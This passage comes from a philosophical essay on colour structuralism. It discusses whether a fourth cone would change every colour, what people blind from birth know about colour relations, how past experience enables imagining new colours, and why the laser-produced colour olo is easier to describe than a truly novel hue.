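The lopsidedness makes her objection harder to press. If the space were perfectly regular, we could imagine someone whose reds and greens had swapped places while every similarity stayed the same. In a space that is irregular enough, any such swap would change some of the similarities. An opponent of structuralism then has to imagine qualities unlike any of our colours, arranged in exactly the same pattern. That may be possible, but it is hard to be sure one has done it.

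### Would a fourth cone change every colour?

If a colour's look depends on its place among all the others, adding new colours might change how the old ones look, depending on which relations matter. Fleming and Shea describe a modest view on which people experience only the relations between things they are actually experiencing, such as a red and a green that are both in front of them. They compare a single experience to the mercury level in a thermometer, which belongs to a scale of possible levels but doesn't represent the rest of the scale.

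On the bolder view, the whole structure of the space affects every experience in it. An experience would then be like the blue dot on a smartphone map, which represents where you are in relation to everything else on the map. If the map covered a larger area, the dot would represent more, even if it hadn't moved. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who holds a view of this kind, thinks a creature able to experience only a single flash of light wouldn't see it as having any particular colour.

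Newall mentions the possibility that all of a tetrachromat's colours are new, but he doesn't pursue it. If so, surgery that gave someone Fred's visual system would change how everything looked, including blue skies and lemons. The patient might not notice that the old colours had changed if their memories of those colours had changed too. Jackson would also be wrong to describe Fred as seeing our colours and at least one more. And Fred's attempts to describe red2 by its neighbours would fail, because when he said that it was nearer to orange than to blue, he would mean his orange and his blue, which his friends have never seen either.

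Fleming and Shea treat the bolder view as a hypothesis and suggest how to test it. Researchers would alter the range of activity that a brain area can produce, then recreate exactly the same local pattern of activity. If the experience differed, that would show that the rest of the structure matters. They cite one suggestive result. Song and colleagues gave people training meant to strengthen the links between two points in the visual field, and it also changed how far apart other, untrained points looked. But the experiment tested spatial distances, not colours, and the training may simply have changed the activity that those points produced.

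Thompson takes a milder position, borrowed from C. L. Hardin, that only a colour's component hues and the relations that follow from them are essential to it. Orange couldn't be orange without looking both reddish and yellowish, but blue might be the same blue in a world without green. He points out that red–green dichromats presumably see blue without ever seeing green. If so, the extra dimension of trichromatic vision didn't change blue and yellow, and a fourth cone might not change any of our present hues.

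Reports from people who are colour-blind in one eye can't settle how much relations to familiar colours convey about a new one, because the good eye gives these people a full colour space. This is true even when they describe seeing an ordinary blue and yellow with the colour-blind eye.

### What blind people know about colour

Psychologists have studied how much people can learn about colour relations from words alone. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper gave people nine colour names, from red and orange to turquoise and violet, and asked them to judge how similar the colours in each of the 36 possible pairs were. They then used the judgements to map the colours, with similar ones close together. In early results, the judgements of 14 sighted people produced the familiar colour circle, while those of six people blind from birth produced two loose clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool colours.

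Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, used a similar task with 16 students blind from birth, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 with normal vision. Each group's judgements placed the colours in a circle. The students blind from birth reversed only the order of gold and yellow and of purple and violet. Their judgements were less consistent, however. A flat map accounted for 44% of the variation in them, compared with 72% for the students who had lost their sight and 79% for the sighted students. The group's map accounted for 83% of the variation in the judgements of one student born blind, close to the best sighted result of 87%, but only 8% for another.

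These students had rarely studied colour. They said they had picked up what they knew from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Ten of the 16 said they had not thought of a rainbow or colour wheel during the task, and their circle was as good as that of the five who said they had.

In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper reported that their blind participants all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, although some overlapped with colour-blind people. One participant, who could see only with rods, was the closest in the study to Mary in her room. This person's judgements roughly resembled those of people with normal vision.

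The colour-blind participants are the best guide to what Fred's friends could achieve. They produced the full circle when they judged colour names, but the circle collapsed along the red–green dimension when they judged the colours themselves. So people can learn the shape of a colour space they can't see, and Fred's friends could perhaps learn to draw his. But Fred's friends would have only him to learn from, while colour-blind people grow up among millions of others who talk about red and green.

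More recent work at Johns Hopkins University tested more than similarity. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 adults blind from birth and 15 sighted adults rated how natural it was to call one object "redder" than another. Both groups found the word most natural for two red objects and least natural for objects of very different colours. In another study, Judy Kim and colleagues asked sighted and blind people what colour various things were, why they had that colour, and how likely two things of the same kind were to match. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, the blind participants didn't always agree that bananas are yellow, but they explained the colours of things in as much depth as sighted people did and gave the same estimates of how likely two bananas were to share a colour.

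Few people would say that the student with the nearly perfect circle knew what red looks like, which counts against the idea that knowing a colour's relations is enough to know what it looks like. A structuralist can reasonably reply that nine names in a circle are a tiny part of the structure of colour. A regular circle also looks the same when turned or flipped, so it lacks the asymmetry that structuralists need. No study has tested someone who knew the whole structure and had never seen a colour.

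Marmor thought that if these students suddenly gained sight, knowing colour names would not enable them to point to the right colours. Some of them might do better than she expected by reasoning from similarities, as Marianna could, but only after they had seen the colours.

### What does past experience contribute?

Macpherson reports that most people say they can't picture a colour they have never seen, and can only think in the abstract that such colours might exist. Yet Hume's missing shade of blue seems easy to picture. The obvious explanation is that people can imagine new colours that are similar enough to old ones, but *Imagining novel colours* points out that this doesn't explain how past experience makes some new colours imaginable and not others.

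*Imagining novel colours* argues that seeing colours gives people know-how, the ability to conceive of the range of experiences in which a new colour would have its place. This is closer to Lewis's view than the alternative the paper rejects, that experience supplies ingredients which the imagination then blends. The argument draws on flavour design and on the Wagner tuba, a brass instrument that Richard Wagner conceived for his *Ring* operas. Wagner presumably had some idea of the sound he wanted before any instrument could make it.

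On the first view, Fred's friends lack an ingredient that no skill could make up for. On the second, they lack a grasp of the fourth dimension. They could learn to calculate with four coordinates, but that is different from being able to vary a colour along the fourth one in imagination, as people can make an imagined blue a little greener. So on the second view they are unlikely to be able to picture red2 through study alone, though they might gain the know-how in other ways, such as by changing their own brains as RoboMary did.

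The two views could lead to different predictions about a patient who has seen only one new colour. If experience supplies ingredients, she should immediately be able to imagine that colour with a little blue in it. If it supplies know-how, she might first need to see colours vary along the new dimension. If the Berkeley laser ever produced a new hue, researchers could test this by showing a volunteer a single example and later asking her to pick out a blend she had only imagined.

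### Why olo is easier to describe

The Berkeley team produced olo by aiming a laser mainly at M cones. It was new to the people who saw it, yet they had little trouble describing it. In invented coordinates, a vivid teal might be at (−0.6, −0.4, 0, 0) and olo at (−0.9, −0.6, 0, 0), in the same direction from grey but 1.5 times as far. Anyone who has seen grey, a pale teal and a vivid teal can continue this series, in which the fourth coordinate is always zero.

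Extrapolating from familiar colours to olo is less reliable than filling Hume's gap, because olo has familiar neighbours on only one side. Nobody can be certain that the series continues in a straight line. A listener may therefore imagine a colour that differs somewhat from olo, but it would be roughly right.

Reddish green is harder to imagine because the point halfway between red and green in ordinary colour space is grey. A listener who knows the words "red" and "green" and what each colour looks like might still be unable to picture the two together. Hardin pointed out that if people can see a reddish green, no three-dimensional space can represent all the colours they can see.

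A novel hue is not made up of familiar colours, and no series of familiar colours leads to it. Newall thinks a tetrachromat could say little more about one than that it is easy to tell from other colours and blends with some of them but not others. Thompson's Fred can also say that his new colour is warm and light, and how many steps separate it from red. But the people who saw olo could call it a teal more vivid than any other, while Fred has no familiar colour to which he could compare his in this way.
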